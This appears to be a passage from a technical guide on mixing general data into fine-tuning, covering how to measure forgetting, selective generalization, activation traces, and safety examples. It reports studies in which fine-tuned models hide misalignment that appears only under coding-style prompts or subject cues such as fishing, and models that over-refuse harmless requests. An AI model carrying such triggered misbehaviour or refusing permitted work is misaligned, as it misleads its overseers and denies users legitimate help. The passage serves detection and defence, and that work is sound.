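| Skills | Questions with checkable answers for every skill that matters | Answers lost and gained |
| Conduct | Harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, unanswerable questions, and false claims by the user | Rates of refusal, invention and agreement; length of answers |

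None of the test data should be in the mix, even reworded. Loss on general text should be measured on two sources, one similar to the text in the mix and one different from it, because a model can keep predicting the kind of text in the mix while getting worse at other kinds.

Tests of a model's behaviour should distinguish a change in behaviour from a loss of knowledge. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did this for sycophancy in *Selective Generalization*, the benchmark discussed in the previous section. They counted a model as sycophantic only if it agreed with a false claim but gave the correct answer when asked directly.

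Detecting rare failures takes many test answers. If none of $n$ independent answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), which is 3% for 100 answers. Asking more questions helps more than sampling more answers to the same few, because questions differ a lot. In their work on what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues found that harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions. They used sets of 24, 320 and 1,414 questions, with 50 or 100 answers to each, and apparent differences between learning schedules shrank as the test grew.

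### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 780 afterwards. It may have lost 20 correct answers and gained none, or lost 100 and gained 80. To find out which, one has to save the model's answers to every question, both before and after fine-tuning.

These counts can also be used to estimate the uncertainty in the drop. If $b$ answers are lost and $c$ gained out of $N$, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. With 20 lost and none gained, it is 0.45 points, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be chance. With 100 lost and 80 gained, it is 1.3 points, so the same drop could easily be chance, even though five times as many answers have changed from right to wrong.

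Some of those answers were only lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* gives a correction for multiple-choice tests with $k$ options. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it makes one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones. With accuracy $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after it, the paper estimates the share of questions lost by chance as

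$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1).$$

With four options and the numbers above, this is $0.2/3 \times 0.22 \approx 1.5\%$. Subtracting it from the 10% of answers lost leaves 8.5%.

This correction is probably too small. Under the same assumption about guessing, a model with 80% accuracy knows 73.3% of the answers and gets another 6.7% by luck. If its knowledge stays the same but it guesses afresh on a second test, three quarters of those lucky answers become wrong, so 5% of all answers change from right to wrong and another 5% change from wrong to right. The formula allows for only 1.3% changing from right to wrong. A safer approach is to test the reference model twice with different random seeds, count how many answers change from right to wrong, and treat only losses beyond that number as evidence of drift.

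A test can also show little forgetting because the reference model did poorly on it to begin with. Suppose a multiple-choice test has $k$ options per question, and the reference model has accuracy $a_0$ and picks at random when it can't work out the answer. The share of questions it can answer without picking at random is then $(k a_0 - 1)/(k-1)$. With four options, this share is 73% for an accuracy of 80% but only 7% for an accuracy of 30%. Skill tests should therefore be ones on which the reference model does well.

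The same paper compares nearly 30 models with their starting checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall. The largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Averaging the scores across all the benchmarks would let the gains offset the losses.

After fine-tuning, a model can lose points on questions it still knows how to answer. Some models specialised in code answered a simple question about a US president and then went on to write code, which made the answer hard for a scoring script to find. Reading a few dozen of the responses that lost points is worth doing before deciding what to add to the mix.

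Averaging over training runs can also hide damage. If one run loses 6 points on French and none on code, and another does the reverse, the average loss is 3 points on each skill, even though each model lost 6 points on one of them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore finds the worst change within each run before averaging over runs.

### Protection that stops near the added examples

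A model can also overfit to the general data, behaving well on the added examples and others like them but not elsewhere. Azarbal and colleagues built a toy task to study this. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had to name a colour when given a point on a square and a "trigger" from one of seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The six categories of words followed one colour rule, and random strings followed another. The model learned both rules perfectly, including for triggers it had not seen.

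The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a new rule for positive emotions only, using nine triggers with 20 data points each. The model learned the new rule, but its accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the model was probably applying the new rule everywhere.

Next, they repeated the fine-tuning with a little general data from one other category:

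- **One trigger with 20 points.** The model gave the right colours for the added trigger but usually not for other triggers in its category, and other categories gained little. Random strings were the exception, since adding one of them restored much of the accuracy on unseen strings.
- **Five triggers with 20 points each.** Accuracy rose on unseen triggers in the added category. When that category was objects, foods, actions or animals, other categories improved too. Negative emotions improved slowly even when they were the added category, and seldom helped the others.

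Azarbal and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance in meaning. Negative emotions are close to positive ones, so the model has trouble applying different rules to them, while random strings are far from both. But random strings also had their own colour rule from the start, which may have made them easier to separate. Either way, testing only the added trigger would have shown perfect protection while almost everything else was still broken.

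The sycophancy experiment from the previous section shows a similar limit in a more realistic task, since only examples about divisors prevented sycophancy on divisor questions. The general data that a mix is most likely to lack are therefore examples of good conduct on the target task.

A good way to detect this kind of overfitting is to leave whole categories out of the mix and test on them. If the mix contains chat, code and web text, for instance, the tests could cover new chat requests, chat requests from another dataset, and a skill the mix lacks, such as translation. If the model does well on the first and badly on the last, the mix is too narrow.

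Coverage may matter less when the aim is to repair a model that is already misaligned. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four types of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations, then on good answers from one combination. Good answers from almost any combination reduced misalignment to near zero on 240 varied prompts.

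Misalignment spread more strongly to requests of the same type than to requests on the same subject. A model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text. Prompts also differed in how much room they left for a harmful answer that still made sense; a request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves very little. A conduct test should therefore include open-ended requests of the same type as the target data, but on other subjects.

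### Traces of the training topic

If the model's weights are available, one can look for overfitting in its activations, the internal states it computes while reading text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

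These differences revealed what the models had learned. When the researchers converted the differences for a model trained on false baking tips into words, they got "Culinary" and other cooking terms. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests made it write text like its training data. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

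The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme whatever the input. Undoing the change along the direction of the average difference made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

Mixing greatly weakened the traces. The researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 texts, about 9% of the mixture, had a clear effect, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The smallest Llama model lost its traces fastest but also learned the false facts less well. Mixing impaired this learning much less in the other two models.

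In another test, they mixed ordinary chat data into harmful datasets of financial, medical and sports advice. This weakened the traces but did not remove them, and the models were still misaligned. The choice of harmful dataset affected the misalignment rate far more than adding chat data did. Kaczér and colleagues, by contrast, removed most of the misalignment with only 5% general data, drawn from a different collection of requests. The choice of general data may explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the two collections directly. Weak traces are therefore a sign that a model has not overfitted to its topic, but not that it behaves safely.

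### Misbehaviour that appears only on familiar prompts

Mixing can also make misalignment harder to find. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat, with the chat answers written by GPT-4.1. They asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to put its answer into a template as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers over three training runs.

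| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On ordinary prompts, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned with even 10% general data in the mix. Under the coding prompt, raising that share to 80% barely reduced misalignment, and some remained when only 5% of the mix was insecure code. Other code templates had a similar effect, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller one.

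With the coding prompt, the models gave the same broad range of harmful answers as models with ordinary emergent misalignment, including answers unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its training loss by becoming worse either in general or only in contexts that resemble the harmful data. Training on ordinary chat data discourages the general change but has little effect on behaviour in a coding context, much as the added trigger in the colour task left other categories unprotected.

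General data in the same format as the target data did not solve the problem. In another experiment, all the training data were recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes had trained the model not to associate misbehavior with the format, so it associated it with the subject instead. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to the ordinary questions, including when only 10% of the recipes were for fish.

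Adding more general-purpose data does not always reduce misalignment on a particular question. When researchers asked GPT-4o for its one wish under the coding prompt, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, and repeated training runs confirmed that this was not due to chance. This is a reason to test the exact mix one plans to use.

GPT-4o trained first on the insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about 0.1% without it, far less often than the models trained on a mix of the two. However, a final stage of general data can also erase the target skill, as described in the section on how much general data to add, so this result is not a clear argument against mixing.

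Dubiński and colleagues raise the possibility that selected mixing, the most effective defence in Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, may hide misalignment in the same way, but they did not test this. Someone with access to the target data can test for it by asking every conduct question twice, once normally and once with the target data's format, system prompt and subject matter. The reference model should answer both versions too, because an odd template can change a model's answers without any fine-tuning. The test is much harder if the harmful examples are an unnoticed part of a large dataset, because the tester does not know which cues to try.

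### Safety examples and excessive refusals

Adding examples of refusals is an older way to protect a model's conduct. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned three base models with LoRA. The safety examples paired harmful requests with safe answers written by GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. Making about 3% of the training data safety examples made the models substantially safer and had little effect on their standard benchmark scores. The base models had no earlier safety training to forget, so the experiment shows that a small number of examples can teach refusals, but it doesn't show how many are needed to preserve them.

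Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as asking how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. A model can learn to refuse whenever it sees a word like "kill" if the training data never pair that word with a helpful answer. Tests that contain only harmful requests would not reveal this problem, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on them.

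Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 safe prompts that contain alarming words. For physical safety, they wrote matched pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. In one pair, the harmful instruction was to explain why one should reduce pollution by blocking a car's exhaust pipe with a potato, and the harmless one replaced this with riding a bicycle. Such pairs are also useful in the training mix, with a refusal for the harmful version and a helpful answer for the harmless one.

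Excessive refusals are still a problem in newer models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides test sets for single requests and for longer conversations. In one conversation about learning a language, a model followed several instructions and then refused a harmless one, a refusal that a test of single requests would have missed.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The causes in this table are the likeliest ones, and a symptom can have several.

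| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| General loss is steady on text like the mix but rises on other text | The general data are too few or too narrow | More distinct examples from more sources |
| General loss rises on all text, even with a larger $p$ | The learning rate is too high, or the model has no spare capacity | A lower or decaying rate, then a larger model |
| General loss is steady but one skill gets worse | The mix contains little of that skill | A fixed quota of examples of that skill |
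| Average accuracy is steady but many answers are lost | Gains cancel losses, or the model is guessing | Two runs of the reference model as a baseline, then more data on the subjects with real losses |
| Answers to all requests become short or take on the target's style | The target answers share one style | General prompts with the reference model's own answers |
| The model complies with more harmful requests | The mix contains few or no refusals | Harmful requests with refusals, paired with similar harmless requests and helpful answers |
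| The model refuses harmless requests | The mix has too many refusals, or alarming words appear only in requests that it refuses | Fewer refusals and more harmless requests with alarming words |
| Conduct is good on ordinary prompts but bad in the target's format or subject | The model has tied bad conduct to features of the target data | Removal or correction of the harmful target examples; general data alone may only narrow the trigger |
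| Activations on unrelated text reveal the target topic | The target examples all share one theme | More varied target data or a larger share of unrelated text |
| The target task improves too little | General data have too much weight, or a KL penalty on the target data opposes the task | A lower $p$ or $\lambda$, or a KL penalty on general data instead |
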